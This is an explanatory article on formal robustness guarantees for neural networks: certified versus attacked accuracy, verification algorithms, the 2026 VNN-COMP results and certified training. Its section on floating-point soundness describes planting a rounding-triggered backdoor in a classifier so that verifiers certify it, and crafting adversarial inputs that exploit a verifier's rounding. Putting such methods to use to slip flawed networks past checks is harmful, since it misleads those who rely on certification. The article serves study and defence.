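# Formal robustness guarantees for machine-learning models, and why accuracy has advanced faster

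## What accuracy measures and what a robustness guarantee states

A machine-learning classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, and assigns it one of a fixed list of labels. Developers fit the model's many adjustable numbers to examples that people have already labelled, rather than writing its rule by hand. Its accuracy is the share of labelled examples it gets right in a test on examples not used in training. A robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof that a particular trained model gives the right label, or at least the same label, for every input in a stated set, most of which nobody has ever tested.

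Accuracy has improved much faster than the supply of robustness proofs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) open *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on an annual contest between programs that look for these proofs, by observing that deep-learning systems perform significantly better than they did some years ago but still largely lack formal guarantees on their behaviour. Whether this should worry someone who wants to put a learned model into a car or an aircraft depends first on what accuracy measures and what a guarantee states.

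### Accuracy is an average

A model's standard accuracy, which many papers call clean or natural accuracy, is the fraction of test inputs for which the model's top-scoring label matches the true one. A model that mislabels 10 of 10,000 test images has a standard accuracy of 99.9%.

If a camera feeds 30 frames a second to a model with 99.9% accuracy, the model mislabels one frame about every 33 seconds on average. If errors on different frames are independent, most will be isolated, and a tracking program could smooth over them. But neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to come in runs. A model could label an hour of video, or 108,000 frames, with the same 99.9% accuracy and make all 108 of its errors in a row, which would be 3.6 seconds of continuous error. The difference between these two patterns matters a great deal for a braking system, but standard accuracy does not distinguish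 them.

The average also doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. It describes performance on inputs that resemble the test set and arrive more or less at random. That assumption fails when an opponent chooses the inputs or when conditions such as the weather change.

### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed how badly a network can fail when someone chooses its input. The researchers took images that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and used optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. They succeeded for every network and every image they tried, usually with changes too small to see, and named the altered images adversarial examples.

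One of their networks for reading handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The failures therefore lie very close to ordinary images, but random testing would almost never find them. Networks that the team had trained separately also misclassified some of the altered images, so the problem was not specific to one network.

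Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, observed that new kinds of attack often defeated defences that had looked successful when published. A proof would end that cycle, at least for the changes it covers, because it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### The property to prove

A robustness proof must state exactly which changes to an input it covers. Researchers call the set of altered inputs the perturbation set, and it usually contains every input within some distance ε, the radius, of the original. Two common distances are ℓ∞, the largest change to any one pixel or feature, and ℓ2, the straight-line distance over all of them.

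Researchers often use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for small colour photographs. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255, each value may change by at most 8 steps, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. This is a change of at most about 3% of the range, but every value can change at once. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values. With up to 17 options for each, the perturbation set of a single picture contains roughly 10^3,780 images, far too many to test one by one.

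Write f_j(x) for the score that the model gives label j on input x, and y for the true label. The model is locally robust at x with radius ε if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and for every label j other than y: f_y(x′) > f_j(x′).

Li, Xie and Li (2020) express this as a minimisation problem in *SoK*, a survey of the field. For each rival label, they look for the altered input at which the true label's lead is smallest. The property holds if that smallest lead is above zero for every rival.

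Suppose a model has two input features, a and b, and the true label's score exceeds the only other label's score by 2a − b. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, this lead is 0.6. Under an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the worst an adversary can do is lower a by 0.1 and raise b by 0.1, which reduces the lead by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, leaving 0.3. The model is therefore robust at this point for every radius below 0.2. The worst case is easy to find here because the lead is a linear function of the input. In a real network the lead is not linear, so a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, has to compute limits on the scores layer by layer or split the problem into many cases.

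### Attacked accuracy and certified accuracy

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the property holds. For most networks nobody can compute it, so researchers find upper and lower bounds on it instead.

To bound robust accuracy from above, researchers run an attack. A popular one, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the model's error while staying inside the perturbation set. Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly after the attack. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that attacks are heuristic and can miss adversarial examples, so attacked accuracy can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it.

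From below, they run a verifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the verifier has proved that the label holds over the whole perturbation set. A sound verifier never certifies a false property. It may, however, run out of time or work with limits that are too loose, and then a robust input goes uncounted. Since the unaltered input itself belongs to the perturbation set, the full chain is

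certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ standard accuracy.

Suppose a model labels nine of ten test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for three of those nine, so attacked accuracy is 60%. A verifier proves the model robust on four of the other six, so certified accuracy is 40%. The remaining two images are undecided. If the model is in fact robust on one of them, but the attack missed an adversarial example for the other, true robust accuracy is 50%, between the two measured figures.

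Tjeng and colleagues could fill in the whole chain for some real networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their verifier was complete, meaning that it always reaches a verdict if it has enough time, and for several small networks it reached one for every test image. The table shows two of these networks alongside two CIFAR-10 networks from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of methods for training networks that verifiers can handle. The first CIFAR-10 network learned from examples that an attack generated during training. The second learned by MTL-IBP, which combines such examples with provable limits on the worst case.

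| Network and ℓ∞ radius | Standard accuracy | Attacked accuracy | True robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 (Tjeng and colleagues) | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% by an earlier method, 95.62% by theirs |
| MNIST, 0.4 (Tjeng and colleagues) | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% by an earlier method, 51.02% by theirs |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, attack-based training (Mao and colleagues) | 78.71% | 35.93% | between 0 and 35.93% | about 0 |
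| CIFAR-10, 8/255, MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 54.28% | 36.02% | between 35.41% and 36.02% | 35.41% |

At the small MNIST radius, both methods made few errors. Out of 10,000 test images, the PGD attack missed 27 vulnerable ones, and the earlier proof method failed to verify 144 robust ones. At the larger radius, PGD overestimated robustness by almost ten percentage points, and the earlier proof method underestimated it by more than thirteen.

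The "about 0" in the third row means that the verifier certified none of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. This result depends on the verifier at least as much as on the network, which may be quite robust even though there is no proof of it. For the MTL-IBP network, the uncertainty shrinks to 0.61 points, but the network classifies only 54.28% of unaltered images correctly, against 91.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Ranking one model's attacked accuracy against another's certified accuracy is misleading, because attacked accuracy can overstate robustness and certified accuracy can understate it.

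### A stable answer can be wrong

Certified accuracy can be computed only when the true labels are known, as they are in a test set that people have labeled. The inputs a model receives in use have no such labels, so a certificate for a new input has to use a weaker property. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines local robustness as this property, which requires the model's output at every x′ within ε of x to equal its output at x. The definition does not involve the true label, so the certificate guarantees only that the output is stable within that distance.

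Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that users easily misread this kind of certificate. It gives a distance within which the predicted class does not change. If the prediction is wrong, the certificate applies to the wrong class. If an attacker altered the image before it reached the model, the distance may be measured from the altered image. Their limiting case is a classifier that returns the same label for everything. Every input receives a certificate, but with ten equally common classes the classifier is right one time in ten. In the ten-image example above, the tenth image, which the model got wrong, might well receive a certificate too.

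Such certificates are still useful. Someone who knows that the original input was clean, and that an opponent can change it by no more than ε, can conclude that the opponent has not changed the answer. Standard accuracy is still needed to estimate how likely the answer was to be right.

Stability can also be the wrong thing to ask for. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, every grey image can be changed into the same uniform mid-grey, so no classifier with more than one label could be robust on all of them. A radius of 0.4 on MNIST comes close to that. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius and altered test images, within the radius, so that people would see a different digit. The network agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images altered by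 an automated procedure and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is roughly the rate of guessing. The proof was sound, and the network kept its original answers as the proof guaranteed, even when the digit had changed. This is much less of a problem at 8/255 on photographs, because changes that small rarely alter what a person sees. But a person still has to choose the perturbation set, and verifiers don't check whether that choice is sensible.

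### One input, a region, all inputs, a whole system

Guarantees also differ in reach, and people often quote a narrow one as if it were broad.

The guarantees described so far are local, meaning that each covers one input and its neighbours. Certified accuracy adds up many local results, one for each test image, and gives no guarantee for an image outside the test set. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, called this the main weakness of the approach. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes running the check on each input as it arrives. This extends the label-free form of the guarantee to new inputs, provided the verifier is fast enough.

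A regional guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a set that someone has described directly, rather than for inputs around a test example. For a network that sets an aircraft's pitch from its altitude and speed, the guarantee might be that the commanded pitch stays below 5 degrees for every altitude between 1,000 and 2,000 metres and every speed between 60 and 90 metres a second. This covers infinitely many readings and needs no labels, because the property itself defines which outputs are acceptable. The set of inputs can be hard to describe. An engineer can write down ranges for altitude and speed, but nobody knows how to express "every picture with a pedestrian in it" as a condition on pixel values. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes obtaining such a specification as one of the key challenges of verification.

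A global guarantee covers all possible inputs. Local robustness cannot hold at every input, because any model that uses more than one label has inputs next to a boundary where its label changes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, address this by letting the model abstain. Their definition requires that two inputs within ε of each other never receive different labels, unless the model abstains on at least one. This guarantees stability but not correctness. A model that always abstained would satisfy the definition, so the guarantee is useful only if the model is also accurate. Checking global robustness on an existing network is harder than checking local robustness at one point, because both inputs vary at once. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most verification work still addresses local robustness.

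None of these covers the whole system around the model, which includes the camera, other software, brakes or control surfaces, and the people who operate it. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, while computers round them, so an answer very close to a boundary may differ in practice. An ℓ∞ certificate is also unlikely to cover a rotated image. Cullen and colleagues fear that people who trust the word "guarantee" will drop other security measures. A system-level guarantee concerns outcomes, for instance that a vehicle never leaves its lane under stated conditions. It may fail even if the network has a certificate, and may hold without one if a simple, trusted controller takes over in time.

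That last possibility is one reason people disagree about whether a critical system may rely on a learned model that nobody has proved anything about. Some people think measured performance is enough if the tests and the operating record are large and representative. Others think the model itself needs proofs. Ladner and colleagues take this view, calling formal guarantees "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical applications. A third view is that engineers can leave the model unproved and make the system around it safe.

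## Proving properties of a trained network

Many verifiers search for both a proof and a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. Most of the research is on networks whose only non-linear step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The other steps multiply values by fixed weights and add them up.

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work:

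y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose y is the true label's score minus the score of the only other label, so the property to prove is y > 0. At least one of the two ReLUs is always zero and the other equals |x|, so y = 1.5 − |x|, which never falls below 0.5. A network with thousands of ReLUs can't be simplified by hand in this way.

### Why exact verification is hard

With each ReLU fixed as either on (passing a positive number through) or off, the network is a linear function, and finding its smallest value over a box of inputs is a routine calculation. The difficulty is the number of on-off combinations. If a ReLU's input has the same sign over the whole perturbation set, its state is decided and it adds no cases, but each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases. The example has two undecided ReLUs and therefore four cases, while a network with 300 has 2^300,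 or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these combinations can never occur, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

In a 2017 paper, Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Here, checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network.

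We can see why finding one is hard by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Edoardo Manino did this for a test set called SAT ReLU, which Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on the 2026 verification competition. Each network encodes a 3-SAT problem, a standard NP-complete puzzle. The problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c".

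One possible encoding turns each variable into an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of one such term per clause, so with true-or-false inputs it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5, a second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables, which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere between. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. The network needs only one ReLU per clause and two per variable, which is also the size of Manino's networks. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

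NP-completeness describes the worst case, and practical instances can be much easier. Four verifiers in the competition solved all 100 of Manino's puzzles, which have up to 100 variables each. Difficulty also depends on how a network represents a function. Another test set, Relusplitter, contains networks that compute the same function as an existing network but have more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

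### Interval bounds

Bound propagation, the approach that takes the least computation, calculates limits on the network's values instead of exact answers. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, starts with a range for each input and works out a range for every value in the first layer, then uses those ranges for the second layer, and so on to the output. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the lower end of each range that has a positive weight and the upper end of each range that has a negative weight.

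In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1. The lower limit for the output is

y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

Since −0.5 is below zero, the calculation does not prove the property, even though the property is true. It treated both ReLUs as able to equal 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1, because interval arithmetic does not track that the two values depend on the same input. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

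Interval arithmetic takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. In exact arithmetic, its bounds are always correct, but they are loose.

### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps track of how each value depends on the input. CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, replaces every undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on CROWN's most developed descendant, give the general form. The verifier looks for numbers a and b such that the output F satisfies

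F(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box.

The smallest value of the right-hand side is easy to find, because it occurs when each input is at whichever end of its range makes the total smaller. If that value is above zero, the network's output is above zero everywhere in the box.

For a ReLU whose input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), the upper line joins the two ends of the curve, which gives u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper lines in the example are

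ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Both ReLUs enter the output with a minus sign, so their upper lines give a lower limit for y:

y ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5.

The two x terms cancel, which completes the proof. Interval arithmetic missed this cancellation because it turned both ReLUs into plain ranges too early.

The slope of the lower line affects the upper limit that the verifier computes for y. With a slope of 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, the result is y ≤ 1.5 − x, which can be as large as 2.5. Interval arithmetic gives a tighter limit of 1.5. If the two slopes are equal, the x terms cancel again and the limit is 1.5, which is the true maximum. A version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks.

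Straight lines still leave a gap between the limits and the true output. At x = 0 the true output is 1.5, while the linear lower limit is 0.5. This gap does not affect the result in the example because the worst case lies at the ends of the range, where the lines touch the curve. But if y fed into another layer, the gap would carry over into that layer's limits, and after several layers the limits could be too loose to prove anything.

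### Branch and bound

When the limit is inconclusive, the verifier can split the problem and try again on each part. Suppose it splits the example at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is zero, so y = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. For x between −1 and 0, y = 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5. Each case is linear and no slack remains. Even interval arithmetic, which failed on the whole range, now gives the correct limit of 0.5.

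This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a limit for each piece, discards the pieces where the limit already proves the property, and splits the others further. If splitting fixes the state of every ReLU, the answer is exact in principle, so the method is complete for ReLU networks, but it can take exponential time, as the problem's NP-completeness suggests. Much of the practical progress has come from reducing the computation in each step and running many steps at once. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces simultaneously on one graphics processor (GPU).

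Splitting the range of each input works when there are only a few inputs. It is infeasible for a CIFAR-10 image, because halving the range of each of its 3,072 values just once would produce 2^3,072 boxes. For images, a verifier usually splits on the state of a ReLU instead, adding the condition that the ReLU's input is positive in one branch and negative in the other. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for multipliers that build these conditions into the linear limits. The verifier can also add inequalities that link several ReLUs, known as cutting planes. In the example, the cutting plane ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1 would have made the interval calculation succeed without any splitting.

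The competition results give a rough measure of how much splitting contributes. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic verifier called SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the people who assembled some test sets had removed the properties that CROWN could prove easily. Still, ordinary attacks seem to find most violations, while most proofs seem to need more powerful methods.

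### The 2026 competition

The competition began in 2020. In 2026 its regular track contained 24 test sets with 3,373 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit. The time limits within a test set should add up to no more than six hours. Thirteen verifiers took part, running on rented machines of equal cost.

A verifier earned 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong one. It earned nothing if it ran out of time. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best verifier on each test set scored 100, which kept large test sets from dominating the total. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so if two verifiers disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce an input that violated the property when the organisers ran the network on it.

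α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 93.8%. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 decided instances. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the program at their direction. They used Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code for two months. (Bak is also one of the competition's organisers.) PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was a distant third.

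These are the results of nine of the verifiers on the regular track, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

| Verifier | Place | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
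| ACT | 10 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The problem is further from solved than a solved share of 93.8% suggests, mainly because of which networks and properties the competition contains.

Almost a third of the instances (1,080) come from a single sentence-classification test set. Its networks have 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and both leading verifiers solved all of its instances. Excluding this test set lowers the winner's share only to 90.9%, so the test set explains little of the high figure.

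More importantly, the image networks are small or the changes to the images are tiny, and often both. The competition's image transformers, small versions of the architecture behind current language models, have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Transformers in ordinary use have millions or billions. The people who built this test set also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The two networks classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the properties allow each colour value to change by 1/255, a single step on the usual scale. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each. The set was harder than a random sample because its builders had removed the pictures where the simplest proof method worked. They had also removed those where an attack succeeded.

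VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is at the other end. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties for it, but they vary too much in difficulty to establish that anyone can certify a network of this size at the radii researchers normally use. Some properties allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all of them. If only one pixel can vary, nearly the whole input is fixed, and many ReLUs may never change state. A proof's difficulty depends on the number of undecided ReLUs and the slack that builds up around them, neither of which is measured by the parameter count.

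The choice of test sets also favours the entrants. A test set needed votes from at least half of the participants to enter the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team had proposed seven of the 24, one of them jointly with other researchers. Teams can also tune their settings for each test set, though the organisers list reducing this among their ideas for future years. Verifiers decide a smaller share of instances when the test material is harder. The winner decided 38 of 60 instances on networks that researchers had trained to be provable, in a sample that deliberately included hard cases. On three traffic-sign networks, verifiers found counterexamples but proved no properties.

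α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solve thousands of problems that are intractable by brute force. But the competition tests verifiers on problems that the field chose because current tools can solve them or nearly can, so the 93.8% figure is not the share of real networks that someone could verify.

### Wrong and unsupported verdicts

The organisers penalised 1,135 answers from eight of the 13 verifiers. Most came from one program, Agate, whose developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it reported. The published count combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. The difference matters for safety because an invalid counterexample raises a false alarm, while a false proof might lead someone to put an unsafe network into service.

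The penalties for wrong results were heavy enough to change the ranking. NeuralSAT gave correct results on 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classification instances but wrong results on 86, which gave it a negative total and a score of zero on that test set.

The error count probably misses some false proofs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that a property holds comes with no comparable evidence. The organisers accept such a claim unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof that no other verifier refutes earns 10 points.

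SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if those outputs stay within the allowed range. Its author, Sarthak Das, calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound" because the search may miss a worse input. The competition still credited it with proving 204 properties, at the same 10 points each as a real proof. NNV, in fifth place, also includes a method for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees. These verdicts may well be true, but the scoring does not distinguish them from proofs.

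On the image-transformer test set, ACT, which came tenth overall, received credit for proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance. However, the people who built the test set had removed almost every instance with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. If some of ACT's proofs were wrong, other verifiers' results might not expose them. On two other test sets, where counterexamples were available, the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers.

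One solution is to test verifiers on questions with known answers, such as Manino's 100 logic puzzles. He knew in advance which of them had solutions. SuperSimple got 14 wrong. CORA, an entrant from the Technical University of Munich, got one wrong but made no other errors.

The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench from networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, so that a verifier can't succeed by assuming a property holds when no attack has found a violation. Of the 60 instances in the 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 and Vibecheck for 39, while SuperSimple's ordinary attack found none. These networks are artificial, however, and don't show how often real networks have counterexamples this hard to find.

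α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the regular track came on SoundnessBench, its own team's test. With 59 correct answers and one wrong, it finished with 440 points, behind Vibecheck's 530 from 53 correct answers and no mistakes. It is a little uncomfortable that the verifier without a single penalty among the top two is the one that an AI model wrote. A clean record on 3,373 instances is good evidence that a program works, but it is evidence of the same kind as a high test accuracy. It doesn't prove the verifier correct.

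### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Even a verifier without bugs can also give a wrong answer because of rounding. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only about 7 significant digits in the 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit format. Both the verifier and the network it examines round after almost every operation, usually in different ways.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this error into an attack. Their three-step method targets MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks.

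They first darken an image until it is at the edge of what the verifier accepts. The verifier certifies the network as robust at one brightness, but not at a brightness lower by less than one ten-millionth. They then use the verifier to find the worst image in the perturbation set, for which the true label barely outscores another. Finally, they make random changes of about two ten-millionths to small patches of that image, staying inside the perturbation set, until accumulated rounding error changes the network's label. The result is an adversarial example in a set where the verifier had ruled them out.

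They did this for five ways of computing the same network, on ordinary processors and on GPUs. Each way rounds differently and needs its own search.

This attack poses only a modest direct danger to a network that was not built maliciously. It works only on inputs where the true label's lead is about as small as the rounding error, and the attacker has to construct such an input. Jia and Rinard reject ad hoc patches such as requiring a larger lead before issuing a certificate. They have a point, because someone would first have to prove how large the rounding error can get, and most verifiers leave out that analysis. Jia and Rinard also consider an attacker who supplies both the network and the input, and who can therefore make the rounding error matter as much as they like.

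Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, take that second threat much further. Some verifiers already guard against their own rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The limits are then certain to contain the exact, real-number answer, which the researchers call theoretical soundness. They show that this doesn't guarantee practical soundness, which means that the limits contain whatever the deployed network computes.

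The reason is that floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In the 32-bit format, take the number 2^24 = 16,777,216. The next number the format can store is 2^24 + 2, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. Now consider a sum that should equal 2:

1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 = 2 when added from left to right,

2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24 = 0 when added from left to right.

A verifier that uses the first order of operations never has to round, so it reports exactly 2, while a machine that uses the second order computes 0. The verifier's bounds therefore hold for the exact mathematical result but not for the machine's output. The order a machine uses depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs it processes together, and can vary from one run to the next.

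The researchers built this kind of sum into a neuron and used it as a switch for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network. They started with a digit-reading network that was 98.11% accurate and that Tjeng and colleagues had used to evaluate their verifier. One altered version kept that accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but fell to 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. In another, the backdoor depended on the order of addition. Using the software library PyTorch on a GPU, this version classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed the same images in groups of ten.

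They then ran ten verifier configurations on the altered networks, including MIPVerify and three set-ups of β-CROWN, an earlier form of the competition's winner. A practically sound verifier should have certified nothing. All ten caught the easiest of the order-based backdoors, four caught the next, and none caught the hardest. Missing the hardest one arguably matters less, because it never switched on in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. But all ten also missed the backdoor that depended on precision, which did switch on.

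These networks are sabotaged, and nobody would get weights like 16,777,216 and −16,777,216 on the same neuron by accident. The result matters most to someone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a verifier to vet it, and less to a company that trains and verifies its own. But the effect isn't limited to sabotaged networks, since Szász and colleagues cite research that produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

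The same gap affects methods other than branch and bound. Some certificates use a limit on how fast a network's output can change, and others use a vote among the network's predictions on noisy copies of an input. Both rely on formulas about real numbers, so both need an argument that the deployed program stays close enough to those formulas.

### Closing the gap

One reply is to make the verifier account for floating-point arithmetic throughout. PyRAT's developers say that it remains sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, and the organisers penalised none of its answers in 2026. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, but their argument implies that careful rounding in the verifier is not enough, because the limits must also follow the order in which the deployed network adds numbers. They prove that interval arithmetic is sound for a machine that always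 uses the same order, if the verifier uses that order and the same precision. For a machine whose order varies, the verifier would need to find the worst possible order, a problem they suspect is NP-hard. They offer no practically sound verifier.

It may be easier to change the deployed network than the verifier. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided that no total exceeds what the machine can store. A network that computes with whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places therefore avoids the ordering problem, and a verifier can bound its rounding error. Both papers mention this option. The verifier must then check the converted network, because conversion changes the weights.

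In earlier years the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted set, to allow for rounding, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026 a counterexample has to lie exactly inside the set, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the result can't count against a rival that claimed a proof. These rules make the scoring reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle borderline cases for any other machine.

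Some ways to catch a faulty verifier take little compute. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value inside it stays within the limits the verifier computed. If the limits for ReLU(x) in the small example were 0 to 0.8, running the network at x = 1 would expose the error, because ReLU(1) is 1. This check can reveal a mistake but can't rule one out, and ACT still received ten penalties, which suggests that the check misses many errors.

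The most thorough protection against bugs in the verifier is to have it output its proof, so that a separate and much simpler program can check it. For the small example, a short proof would split the range at x = 0. For the upper half, it would add y = 1.5 − x and x ≤ 1 to get y ≥ 0.5, and the lower half would be the mirror image. The checker only has to confirm that the two halves cover the whole range and that the arithmetic is right, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose where to split. Because a bad proof would fail the check, it would matter much less whether a person or an AI model wrote the verifier, or how many bugs it has.

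For a large network, the proof may contain a huge number of cases, and storing and checking them takes time. Research on proof output is growing, but the competition doesn't require it yet, and the organisers call it a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof in exact fractions describes the network as a function of real numbers, so a user would still have to show that the deployed machine computes the same function closely enough.

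## Training networks so that they can be certified

When a verifier fails to certify an ordinarily trained network, it is usually because the network isn't robust. Ordinary training rewards correct labels only on unaltered images, so an adversarial example often exists and the robustness claim is false. But a verifier can also fail to certify a robust network.

Adversarial training can make a network much harder to fool, but it does little to make the network's robustness provable. Developers run an attack on each training image and adjust the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer network this way for CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network correctly labelled 88.23% of unaltered test images, and 73.26% after AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong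 attacks. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

De Palma used one of the methods described below to train another network with the same architecture. Its accuracy under attack was slightly lower, at 70.71%, but the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images. The two networks are about equally hard to attack, but the second is much easier to prove robust. The contrast is weaker on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, where the adversarially trained network reached 17.4%.

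The difference comes from how the weights affect the verifier's limits. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 values with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each value can vary by 0.01 either way. Interval arithmetic then allows the sum to vary by 0.1, ten times as much. The 100 changes rarely all push the sum in the same direction, so the true variation is usually far smaller. If this happened at each of seven layers, the intervals would become ten million times as wide, apart from whatever the ReLUs cut off. Neither ordinary nor adversarial training discourages this growth, because both depend only on the network's outputs for particular images.

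### Training on a bound

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the true label leads by a wide margin and large when it trails. With two labels, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^−lead). Training for robustness replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss in its perturbation set:

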